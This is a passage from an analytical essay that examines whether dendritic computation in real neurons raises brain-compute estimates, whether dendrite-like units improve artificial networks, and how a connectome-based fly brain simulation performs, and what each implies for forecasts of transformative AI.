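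Calcium spikes arise in a different part of the cell. The large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the six-layered cortex send a thick "apical" dendrite towards the surface of the brain, where it splits into a tuft of fine branches. Channels in the membrane near the split let calcium in when the voltage is high enough, which can produce a large, prolonged calcium spike. When a spike from the cell body travels back up the dendrite and coincides with input to the tuft, the cell can fire a burst of spikes instead of one. The burst signals to downstream neurons that both ends of the cell received input at about the same time.

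### Slices, living animals and simulations

Researchers have studied dendritic spikes most closely in slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish. They can control where and when inputs arrive by releasing glutamate at chosen synapses one after another. But a slice has almost none of the background activity of a working brain, and some dendritic effects are strongest when inputs arrive together at neighbouring synapses. Slice experiments therefore show that dendrites can spike, but not how often they do so during normal brain activity.

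Recordings from living animals suggest that dendritic spikes are common. Carlsmith cites Moore and colleagues (2017), who found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. Energy is scarce in the brain, so a process that uses so much of it probably does something useful. The recordings are weaker evidence about what the spikes do, because when Carlsmith was writing, experimenters had no reliable way to measure the full pattern of inputs reaching a neuron's dendrites in a living brain. Without the inputs, they could not work out what the dendrites computed.

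Simulations avoid this problem because the modeller chooses the inputs. A biophysical model divides a neuron into many small compartments, gives each its measured shape and ion channels, and solves equations for the voltage in all of them. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) took such a model of a pyramidal neuron and asked how simple a formula could predict its output. They settled on a network with two layers:

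firing rate = g( a₁ s(sum of inputs to branch 1) + a₂ s(sum of inputs to branch 2) + … )

Each branch adds up its own weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function s. The cell body then weights the branch outputs by a₁, a₂ and so on, adds them, and applies a final function g. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes the branches as the hidden layer of a small artificial network and the cell body as its output layer.

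According to Carlsmith, the two-layer formula explained 94% of the variation in the simulated cell's response, while a single-layer formula, which treats the cell as a point neuron, explained 82%. Including the branches therefore accounted for two thirds of the variation that the point neuron missed, but the point neuron already accounted for most of the total. The two-layer formula predicted only average firing rates, which are easier to predict than the timing of each spike.

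In a later simulation, Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) gave a model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron the kind of input it would receive in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with more than 90% accuracy without treating its branches separately, by adding all the inputs together and applying one nonlinear function to the total, which is close to a point neuron. How much the branches matter may depend on the input as well as on the cell.

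### Exclusive-or in human dendrites

Gidon and colleagues (2020) found a new kind of dendritic spike by recording simultaneously from the cell body and apical dendrite of human neurons in layers 2 and 3, according to Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. These calcium spikes were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and became smaller as the input grew stronger, unlike ordinary spikes, which stay about the same size however strong the input.

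Spikes that are largest at threshold and shrink with stronger input could let a dendrite compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One input alone brings the dendrite to threshold and produces a large spike, while both together push it past threshold and produce a smaller one.

A point neuron cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which requires it to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, and the neuron fires when both inputs are on. For decades, this limitation was a textbook reason for giving artificial networks more than one layer.

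Gidon's group recorded the unusual response in human tissue, but they showed the XOR in a computer model built around it. Two inputs of the right strength may rarely reach such a dendrite in a working brain. Shapira and colleagues note that rat neurons in the same layers lack this current, so the finding cannot explain what mammalian neurons do in general.

Even if single human neurons compute XOR all the time, a function that once seemed to need a network, this adds very little to an estimate of the brain's compute, because XOR takes only about half a dozen operations. It can be calculated as max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1), where s is the sum of the two inputs. This expression equals 0 when s is 0, 1 when s is 1, and 0 when s is 2.

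### Imitating one cell with a network

Beniaguev and colleagues measured a cell's complexity by finding the smallest artificial network that could imitate the cell. They started from an existing biophysical model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal neuron, with 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites and recorded the voltage at the cell body. Then they trained networks to predict the voltage and whether the cell would spike in each millisecond.

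AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the network predicts spikes. It is the probability that the network scores a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random millisecond without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

A network with one hidden unit imitated a simple integrate-and-fire neuron with a score of 0.997. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate the layer 5 cell. Beniaguev and colleagues succeeded with a convolutional network, which slides the same learned filters along the recent input, but it needed seven layers of 128 channels each. It scored 0.991 and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

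They then removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell but kept the AMPA currents, and one hidden layer of 128 units was enough for the same accuracy. That network gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, even though the cell still had its calcium channels and occasionally produced calcium spikes. In this model, most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which also helped distant synapses influence the cell body.

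Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs. Its first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications per simulated millisecond, one for each combination of input, filter position and channel. All seven layers together perform roughly 10 million multiplications per simulated millisecond, each followed by an addition. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons.

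Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound, because a smaller network might do the same job and their training might have failed to find it. They published their simulated data so that others could search for one.

### The same cell with 8,000 parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used those data to test a different design. A convolutional network has no memory of its own and has to work out the state of the cell afresh from the recent input. Spieler and colleagues gave their artificial neuron 20 memory values that fade over time, much as voltages and ion concentrations do in a real cell. In each millisecond it goes through four steps:

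1. Each input has a trace that jumps when a spike arrives and then fades over about 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with 40 hidden units reads the traces and the memory values, and proposes changes to the memory.
3. Each memory value fades at its own learned rate and takes in its proposed change.
4. A weighted sum of the memory values gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

This design matched the seven-layer network's accuracy on spikes with about 53,000 parameters instead of 10 million, and predicted the voltage much better. A branched version, which first sums neighbouring synapses along 45 virtual branches, needed only about 8,000 parameters. It worked because neighbouring inputs in the data usually sat on the same real branch. When Spieler and colleagues grouped the inputs without regard to their order, the branched version's accuracy fell.

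The cell is still more complicated than a point neuron. A leaky integrate-and-fire model fitted to the same data scored only 0.912, about ten times as far from a perfect score as the branched version. Accuracy also fell considerably when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer or used fewer than about 10 memory values. Simple models miss something the dendrites do, but a model with the right structure can reproduce it with far less computation than the 2020 result suggested.

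The layer sizes determine the new compute requirement. The small network performs (1,278 + 20) × 40 multiplications to compute its hidden units and 40 × 20 more to update its memory. Including additions and the fading traces, the total is about 110,000 FLOP per millisecond, or 1.1 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. The branched version has 4,500 virtual synapses because it samples each input several times. It needs about 2.5 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, counting about four operations per synapse and a much smaller hidden layer.

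Most of that computation is for synapses that have received no spikes. Because all the traces fade at the same rate and the hidden units begin by taking weighted sums of them, a program could get the same output by storing the 40 sums, letting them fade, and looking up a synapse's weights only when a spike arrives there. With about five spikes arriving per millisecond, the unbranched version would then need about 4,000 FLOP per millisecond, or 4 × 10⁶ FLOP/s. This is only about four times as much computation as in the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which has no dendrites.

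| Imitation of the layer 5 cell | FLOP/s for one neuron | 10¹¹ neurons | 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Leaky memory neuron | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Branched version | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Leaky memory neuron, updated only by spikes | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

The last column is probably fairer. Multiplying by 10¹¹ treats every neuron in the brain as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest kinds, but most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. Counting only the cortex cuts each figure by a factor of about six. That count still overstates the computation in smaller cortical cells, and it leaves out some elaborate neurons elsewhere.

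These figures could also be too low. Everything in the table imitates a simulation, and the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann, one of Carlsmith's experts, doubted that such simulations necessarily capture what a real neuron does. Random input may seldom contain the tight clusters that set off the strongest dendritic effects, so a network could score well while reproducing those effects badly. Real neurons can have up to 10,000 synapses, while the simulated cell had 1,278 inputs. The extra synapses would add only a little computation to the last method, because it works spike by spike, but an accurate imitation might also need more memory values.

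### Human cells are harder to imitate than rat cells

The layer 5 cell came from a rat, and human neurons may be more complex. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared 12 biophysical models of human pyramidal neurons with 12 of rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, which PNAS published in July 2026 under a different title.

Instead of searching for the smallest network that could imitate each cell, they trained the same three-layer convolutional network on all of them and measured how well it did. They adjusted the input so that every cell fired about once a second, since a difference in firing rates could have distorted the comparison. They then converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index. The data page for the published paper, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, gives the formula:

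FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is always log₁₀(100), which is 2. For an AUC of 0.99, the numerator is log₁₀(10), which is 1, so the index is 0.5. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. A higher index means the network did worse.

The human cells averaged 0.38 (range 0.31 to 0.43) and the rat cells 0.22 (range 0.19 to 0.25), with no overlap between the two groups. The most complex rat cells were in layer 5, while the most complex human cells were in layers 2 and 3, which take up a larger part of the human cortex.

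To find the cause, Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 cells rat synapses. The gap between the species narrowed but did not close, so dendrite shape explains part of it. Total dendritic area alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. Human synapses, which have larger conductances and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage, accounted for much of the rest. Either property alone raised the index only slightly.

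The size of the difference is easy to misread. Working backwards through the formula, the averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. The network's shortfall from a perfect score was roughly twice as large for the human cells. That does not mean that a human neuron performs twice as much computation, or 1.7 times as much, as the ratio of the two indices might suggest. The index has no units of FLOP, and Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that its value depends on which network they chose. (The order of the cells stayed much the same when they tried networks with two or seven layers.)

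Aizenbud and colleagues tried only convolutional networks, a design that Spieler and colleagues had greatly improved on for the rat cell. A network with memory might model human cells almost as easily as rat cells. Aizenbud and colleagues also placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so larger cells gave the network more inputs, which may explain some of the effect of dendritic area. The dendrites in these models were passive apart from their synapses. They had no calcium spikes, so the index leaves out the XOR-like response that Gidon's group found in human cells.

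Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release about the study, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, suggests that the work may inspire AI built from units that are themselves deep and powerful. The study gives a reason to try that, but it measured only how hard the cells are to predict.

### A limit from the shape of the tree

Carlsmith also presents an argument that dendrites cannot add much computation, whatever the details of how they work. The argument came from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the funder and now the head of Anthropic, who suggested that most dendritic computation consists of applying nonlinear functions to sums of some of a neuron's inputs. This would happen at the junctions where dendrites branch, and a branching tree cannot have more of these junctions than it has inputs.

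Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP per addition and 10 FLOP per nonlinear function. A point neuron then needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among 10 branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own function, the branches need 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOP. The cell body needs another 20 to combine their outputs, for a total of 1,120. The more capable neuron therefore needs only 11% more computation. Even with as many branches as inputs, the computation would rise only about elevenfold.

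The weakness of this argument is that it counts one operation for every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's whole-brain estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives. If each of 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, and the simplest model uses 1 FLOP to process it. A dendritic branch may have to update its nonlinear function every millisecond, even when no spike arrives. With 100 branches, that would mean at least 100 operations per millisecond, compared with one in the simple model. Carlsmith concludes that 100 or 1,000 extra nonlinear functions could raise the estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

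How serious this is depends on how many branches act separately. Shapira and colleagues describe a simulation in which a human pyramidal neuron from layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Using Carlsmith's figure of 11 FLOP per branch, updating 25 branches every millisecond takes 275,000 FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within his original range. Twenty-five may be too few, because branches can also interact nonlinearly without producing full spikes, but it would take about 100 branches per neuron for the total to pass 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

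Several of Carlsmith's experts were sympathetic to the tree argument, but Druckmann was sceptical. Voltage in a dendrite travels in both directions, so a spike in one branch can change how another responds, which a simple tree of sums leaves out. The branched version of the leaky memory neuron allows every branch to interact with every other and takes about 90 times as much computation as the 25-branch calculation. The true requirement may lie between the two, since real branches can influence each other only through the dendrites that connect them.

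### Whether a cell that is hard to imitate computes a lot

The largest estimates assume that a neuron does as much computation as the network needed to predict its behavior. Carlsmith's counterexample is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do everything a supercomputer can.

The computation needed to imitate a neuron also depends heavily on the model used. The branched leaky memory neuron needed about 1/800 as much computation as the seven-layer network to imitate the same simulated cell. Such a large reduction from redesigning the model shows that the seven-layer network's figure did not measure the cell's own computation.

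Beniaguev and colleagues also point out that training can change the weights in every layer of an artificial network. But in a neuron, they assume that learning changes only the synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the imitating network, and that fixed biology sets the other layers. A single cell could therefore learn only a small fraction of the huge variety of functions that a seven-layer network can learn.

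One proposed test is to train a single neuron on a task that would normally require a network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do this, but simulated neurons have since done better than he expected. In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) showed that a simulated neuron can learn computations usually associated with networks by changing only the strengths of its synapses.

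*What can a neuron compute* (June 2026) took this further with a method called TwinProp. It uses a network that imitates a detailed model of a rat layer 5 neuron, and backpropagates through this "digital twin" to find good strengths and positions for the detailed model's synapses. The simulated neuron could then classify natural images and sounds far better than a point neuron. It also solved XOR and 10-bit parity (deciding whether the number of ones among ten inputs is odd). Performance dropped markedly without the NMDA currents or the branching structure.

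This is good evidence that dendrites can do useful computation, but much weaker evidence that they do an enormous amount of it. A digital circuit can compute the parity of ten bits with nine XOR operations, while the seven-layer network uses 20 million FLOP for every millisecond of the cell's activity. To support a figure that high, an experiment would have to find a task that a single cell performs well and that no small artificial network can perform as well.

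It is also unclear whether a real neuron could find the settings that TwinProp found. The method needs an accurate copy of the cell and a precise error signal for every synapse, and it moves synapses to wherever they are most useful. Without such help, dendrites can even hurt performance. *Improving a cortical pyramidal neuron model's classification performance* (2023) describes a detailed pyramidal neuron model that was worse at classifying recordings of heartbeats than a single-layer perceptron, which is essentially a point neuron. A constraint on the model's weights caused the poor performance, and feeding it mirrored copies of the inputs improved its performance significantly.

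### What dendrites add to a forecast

Dendritic spikes clearly pass the first of the four questions for any mechanism, because experimenters have recorded them in living animals. They probably also pass the second. Besides the energy argument, Carlsmith cites work by Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2017) suggesting that active dendrites help make spatial navigation reliable. The evidence is weaker for particular computations such as XOR, since nobody has shown that a living brain uses dendritic spikes to compute it.

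The answer to the third question weakens the case for a later date. A digital system can reproduce the cell's output, and the least computation known to be enough for this has fallen from 2 × 10¹⁰ to a few million FLOP/s per neuron. On the fourth question, artificial networks already have the abilities that single neurons have shown in simulation. Their hidden layers let them compute XOR and parity and recognize images, so each unit doesn't need to do these tasks alone. Copying dendrites might still reduce the computation that networks need, which would be a reason to forecast an earlier date.

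If machines did need as much computation as the brain, the delay formula would give a delay in years for each estimate, where k is the estimate divided by Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Estimate for the brain | k | Delay at G = 10.7 | Delay at G = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁶ (cortex, updated only by spikes) | 60 | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 4 × 10¹⁷ (cortex, branched version) | 400 | 2.5 years | 4.7 years |
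| 2.5 × 10¹⁸ (whole brain, branched version) | 2,500 | 3.3 years | 6.1 years |
| 2 × 10²¹ (whole brain, seven-layer network) | 2,000,000 | 6.1 years | 11.3 years |

The bottom row is now only of historical interest, because networks that need less computation imitate the same cell equally well. The other rows imply a delay of about two to three years at the faster growth rate, or twice that if training data had to grow in proportion to model size.

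Few forecasters should apply even the smaller delay in full, because it assumes that machines need to match the brain's computation, which their record so far makes doubtful. A forecaster who gives that assumption a 10% chance, and expects a 2.5-year delay if it is true, should move the average of the forecast later by about three months.

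## Whether dendrite-like units improve artificial networks

If dendrites supply something that current designs lack, a network with dendrite-like units should do better than an ordinary network that uses the same resources. Several groups have tested this, and their results depend heavily on which resource they held equal and how large the networks were.

### Fewer weights on small images

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) built a network whose two hidden layers represent dendrites and cell bodies. Each dendrite samples 16 pixels and feeds a single cell body. The two layers combine their inputs as in the two-layer formula that Poirazi, Brannon and Mel fitted to a simulated neuron. The comparison network is fully connected, so every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Both networks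 learn by backpropagation.

This design removes most of the weights before training starts. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a fully connected unit in the first layer has 784 weights and a dendrite has 16, which is 49 times fewer.

On five standard sets of small images, the dendritic networks matched the best accuracy of the fully connected ones with 10 to 1,000 times fewer weights. The preprint (Nature Communications published the final paper in 2025) gives these top accuracies for dendrites that each sample one 4-by-4 patch of the image:

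| Images | Dendritic network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.0% | 49.1% |

Unlike the dendritic networks, the fully connected networks also overfitted as they grew, improving on the training images while getting worse on new ones. The dendritic networks had a larger advantage when each batch of training images came from a single category, which tends to make a network overwrite what it learned from the previous batch. Under this training, the patch-sampling network scored 59.7% on the clothing images and the fully connected one scored 28.5%. But training cycled through the categories 50 times, which made the task easier than learning each category once and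 retaining it.

The fully connected network is a weak baseline for image recognition. Convolutional networks, which also process small patches, have scored above 90% on CIFAR-10 for years. Chavlis and Poirazi also compared dendritic networks with networks that had equally few connections, placed at random. When both kinds sampled pixels in the same way, the dendritic networks were still more efficient, but by a smaller margin. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having few connections and processing local patches, both of which engineers already knew how to do without dendrites.

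### Which cost to hold equal

FORTH's *Artificial Neural Networks with Dendrites* (2025), a press release from the institute where Chavlis and Poirazi work, presented the network as a solution for "energy-hungry AI systems". Having fewer weights does not guarantee that. A fair comparison has to take account of several costs:

- The number of weights in the finished network, which determines how much memory it needs.
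- The FLOP needed to train and run it. Chavlis and Poirazi's program keeps the missing connections as zeros and resets them after every training step, so it does more arithmetic than an ordinary network with the same number of units.
- Training effort, including how long each network trains and how carefully its developers tune the settings. Default settings may happen to suit one design better.
- Weights that a network stores during training and discards afterwards.

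A group that includes Poirazi has since held both weights and FLOP equal on a much harder task. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, used units with K branches. Each branch applies a nonlinear function σ to its own weighted sum of all the inputs x, and the unit adds up the results:

output = σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x) + … + σ(w_K·x)

A layer of D ordinary units with D inputs has D² weights. A layer of D′ dendritic units with D′ inputs and K branches per unit has K × D′² weights. The two layers have the same number of weights when D′ = D / √K, so a network whose units have four branches has half as many units for the same number of weights.

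Wu and colleagues put dendrite-like units into ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and trained it on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With the same amount of computation, the dendritic networks performed about as well as the ordinary ones, as long as they had at least a quarter as many units as the standard ResNet-18. The same was true after pruning 85% of the weights. They conclude that the extra learning capacity in earlier dendritic models probably came from sparse connections and less redundancy.

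They did find a different advantage. Fewer units means fewer outputs to move between layers, and moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. This could make AI cheaper to run, but it isn't evidence that ordinary units lack an ability. Four of the ten authors are inventors on related patents.

### Trees against bare cell bodies

Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, built a system called DendriNet to vary the features of dendrites separately. Each branch receives excitation E, inhibition I and a weighted input C from branches further out, and combines them by one of two rules:

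additive: u = E − I + C

shunting: u = (E + C) / (1 + E + I + G)

G is the total strength of the connections from the outer branches. An S-shaped function then turns u into the branch's output. Under the shunting rule, inhibition divides the signal instead of subtracting from it, which is closer to how a real membrane behaves. For a branch at the tip of the tree with E = 2, raising I from 0 to 3 halves u, from 2/3 to 1/3.

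On CIFAR-10, Safaai and colleagues compared neurons that had 120 branches with neurons that received all their input at the cell body. Every neuron had 600 excitatory and 600 inhibitory synapses. The branched neurons performed better in small populations, but their advantage shrank as the populations grew. With 64 neurons, a tree with all its branches attached directly to the cell body kept a small advantage under the additive rule and no clear advantage under the shunting rule.

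Even this comparison favours the branched network, because the two networks had equal numbers of synapses only after training. To learn where to put its synapses, each branch stores a candidate weight for every possible input and uses only the strongest. With 64 neurons, the branched network trained 47.2 million parameters, about 120 times as many as the unbranched network's 0.4 million. A developer could discard the unused candidates before deployment, but training would still require storing and selecting among them.

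Adding more levels of branching did not help. The group arranged 120 branches in four ways, from one level to four, and gave every network 409,946 trainable parameters. On clean images, accuracy fell as the trees got deeper, slightly under the shunting rule and more under the additive one. So a neuron that is harder to imitate, like the human cells in Aizenbud's study, is not necessarily better at learning a task.

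The best design also depended on how the researchers corrupted the images. Deep shunting trees kept more of their accuracy than deep additive ones when the researchers added random noise to each pixel, but the additive trees did better when whole images were strongly brightened or dimmed. Under strong noise, neurons without dendrites beat both kinds, even with equal numbers of synapses. Pooling many inputs before the nonlinear step probably averages out some of the noise. Spreading a shunting neuron's 6,000 synapses over two branches instead of 120 raised its accuracy under noise by 13.9 percentage points.

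The largest DendriNet test replaced two large layers of AlexNet. With about 1.4 million weights kept after training, the shunting trees beat sparse ordinary layers by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet. But AlexNet's original layers, pruned to a similar size and retrained, did about as well as the trees, though they had the advantage of starting from trained weights. Every replacement scored below the unmodified AlexNet.

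### How complex each unit should be

In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) instead studied how best to divide a fixed budget between the number of units and the complexity of each. They used networks of the leaky memory neurons that had imitated a single cell with few parameters. If each of N neurons has k internal parameters and c connection weights, the budget is P = N(k + c).

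The two tasks were adding two spoken digits, presented as spikes, and predicting the next character in 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text. Performance improved with more neurons and with more complex neurons. Under a fixed budget, neurons of intermediate complexity performed best. Quadrupling the budget on the Wikipedia task changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

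They explain the optimum with a formula for the useful information that a layer carries:

information = ½ × [log₂(1 + s × 1^(−β)) + log₂(1 + s × 2^(−β)) + … + log₂(1 + s × N^(−β))]

Here s is each neuron's signal-to-noise ratio, which rises with k up to a limit, and β measures how much the neurons duplicate each other. More complex neurons make each term larger but leave fewer terms. In an invented example where P is 10,000, c is 10, s is (k/10)² and β is 0 (no duplication), the neurons together carry about 7 bits if each has 1 internal parameter, 415 if each has 30, and 303 if each has 100, so neither extreme works well.

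Networks with the same number of parameters can take very different amounts of time to run on a graphics chip, but Spieler and colleagues report that the optimum also appears when they hold FLOP or running time equal. A more serious limitation for forecasting is that they compared networks within one family, so the result does not show that any of them beats a transformer. They also found a similar trade-off in transformers between the number of attention heads (self-attention calculations run in parallel within a layer) and the size of each. Transformer designers may already have found a good balance by trial and error.

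Complex units can also make other kinds of built-in structure less useful. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) compared networks in which each neuron received related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, with networks in which each received the same number of random inputs. Related inputs improved accuracy on spoken digits and filmed gestures, but the advantage shrank as the neurons gained memory values, and it disappeared on the spoken digits.

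Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, chose a task that should suit dendrites especially well. Their four classes of data differ only in which of 200 inputs rise and fall together, so no single input identifies the class. Four branched neurons learned the task by moving their synapses during training, and synapses with correlated inputs gathered on the same branches. Performance fell when they shuffled the synapses or removed the branches' nonlinear functions. The shuffling changed more than the clusters, so it does not prove that the clusters were necessary.

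The baselines included dense and sparse ordinary networks with matched numbers of weights. They also included quadratic discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that is the best possible classifier for this task once the inputs are suitably transformed. The experiment is useful evidence about what clustered synapses might do in a brain, but engineers already have a good solution.

### Language models and robots

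Few, if any, published studies have tested dendritic units in a large language model. Wu and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of a transformer with dendritic units and reached conclusions similar to those for ResNet-18, but they used image and speech datasets. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) describes a language model of 1.3 billion parameters with tree-shaped layers. These trees choose which small part of a layer to use, whereas dendrites combine inputs. With 83% or 94% sparsity, the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, was typically within 10% of the ordinary model's. This shows that developers can train sparse trees at that size, but not that dendritic units would help.

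The most striking positive result comes from robotics. *DS-VLA* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added three layers of spiking neurons with two dendritic branches each to a model that reads camera images and instructions, and used the combined system to control a simulated robot arm. The system succeeded in 91.6% of ordinary trials, a lower rate than three of its four rivals. When the researchers disturbed the arm's movements and forced its gripper to close, the system succeeded in 87.4% of trials and the best rival in 39.5%.

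That is a large difference in an area where machines are still weak. But the competing models differ from DS-VLA in much more than dendrites, and the controlled test removed a gate that inhibits the branches but kept the branches. Crediting the dendrites would require repeating the experiment with unbranched neurons.

### Why large models do not use them

One explanation is that the benefit disappears at scale. DendriNet's advantage shrank as populations grew, and dendritic units only matched ordinary ones on ImageNet. Chavlis and Poirazi's networks gained partly by overfitting less when training used each image 15 to 50 times. Overfitting is usually a smaller problem for language models, which are trained on most of their text only a few times.

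However, Chavlis and Poirazi's largest gain was on their hardest set of images, and in Spieler's networks larger budgets favoured more complex neurons.

The other explanation is that nobody has tried dendrites properly because current graphics chips are fastest at multiplying large, dense matrices, which are tables of numbers with few zeros. Scattered connections fill much of the table with zeros, but the chip can still end up doing much of the same work. Spieler's networks are at a further disadvantage because they process a sequence one step at a time, while a transformer can train on all the positions at once.

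Hardware probably explains why some designs remain untested, but not the ImageNet result. Wu's branches use ordinary dense multiplication, and they still learned no better than point neurons given equal resources. Developers have also adopted designs that are awkward to run when they worked well enough. Many leading language models use a "mixture of experts", in which each word activates only some parts of the network, even though this can mean moving data between machines. The evidence therefore suggests that the benefit of simple branched units fades with scale, but it leaves the question open for sparse or recurrent ones.

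### A result that would move a forecast

To test dendritic units convincingly, researchers would train transformers with and without them on the same text at several scales, perhaps from 10²⁰ FLOP to GPT-3's 10²³. They would put equal effort into tuning both designs, count the arithmetic done on discarded weights, and measure how much compute each design needs to reach the same error on new text.

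The trend across scales would matter more than any single result. If dendrites cut the compute needed by a factor of four at 10²⁰ FLOP and two at 10²², the saving would disappear by 10²⁴ if the trend continued, and leading developers have far more compute than that. A steady twofold saving would be worth about three and a half months at 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, but forecasts may already account for it because they assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. A steady saving of threefold or more from this one change would be a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, by up to about six months for a factor of three. The design would also have to reduce running time, since doing less arithmetic saves no money if the chips sit idle.

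Forecasters would have reason to predict a later date if dendritic networks could learn a task that ordinary networks could not learn at any practical size. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) comes closest to claiming this. Its dendritic network learned several control tasks together far better than an ordinary network with 500,000 more non-zero weights. The paper attributes the gap to interference between tasks and argues that adding units would not fix it. But the dendritic network also had sparse activity, so dendrites may not explain the whole gap. Today's language models use ordinary units and learn many tasks together, so such interference is unlikely to be a general barrier.

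## Whether simple neuron models reproduce real brain circuits

The experiments on dendrites mostly concern one cell at a time. Researchers can also model a whole circuit with simple neurons and check whether it behaves like the real one. If it does, the detail inside each neuron probably matters less. Such a model requires a wiring diagram of the circuit, which researchers now have for a few small animals.

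### What a connectome records and leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers stain a dead brain with heavy metals, slice it very thinly and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Those corrections took 33 person-years for FlyWire, the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The result is a table of how many synapses each neuron makes onto every other neuron.

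The table leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, and the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Electron microscopy gives little information about receptors and often misses direct electrical contacts between cells. It also cannot capture signals that travel outside synapses, or how learning changes connections. Modellers have to guess or fit all of this, so a simulation can fail because its data are incomplete even if its neurons are detailed enough.

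### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each has a voltage v, measured from its resting level, and an input g:

dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When an excitatory neuron spikes, it raises the input g of each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and an inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount. A neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts. Solving the equations shows that one spike at one synapse raises v by at most 0.04 millivolts, so a silent neuron needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire. Every neuron has the same constants. Shiu and colleagues took them from earlier work, except the 0.275 millivolts, which they fitted to the known response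 of one feeding neuron to sugar.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron for this movement fire in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection weights, that neuron fired in 1 of 100 runs, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the flies' movements with the model's predictions.

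| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

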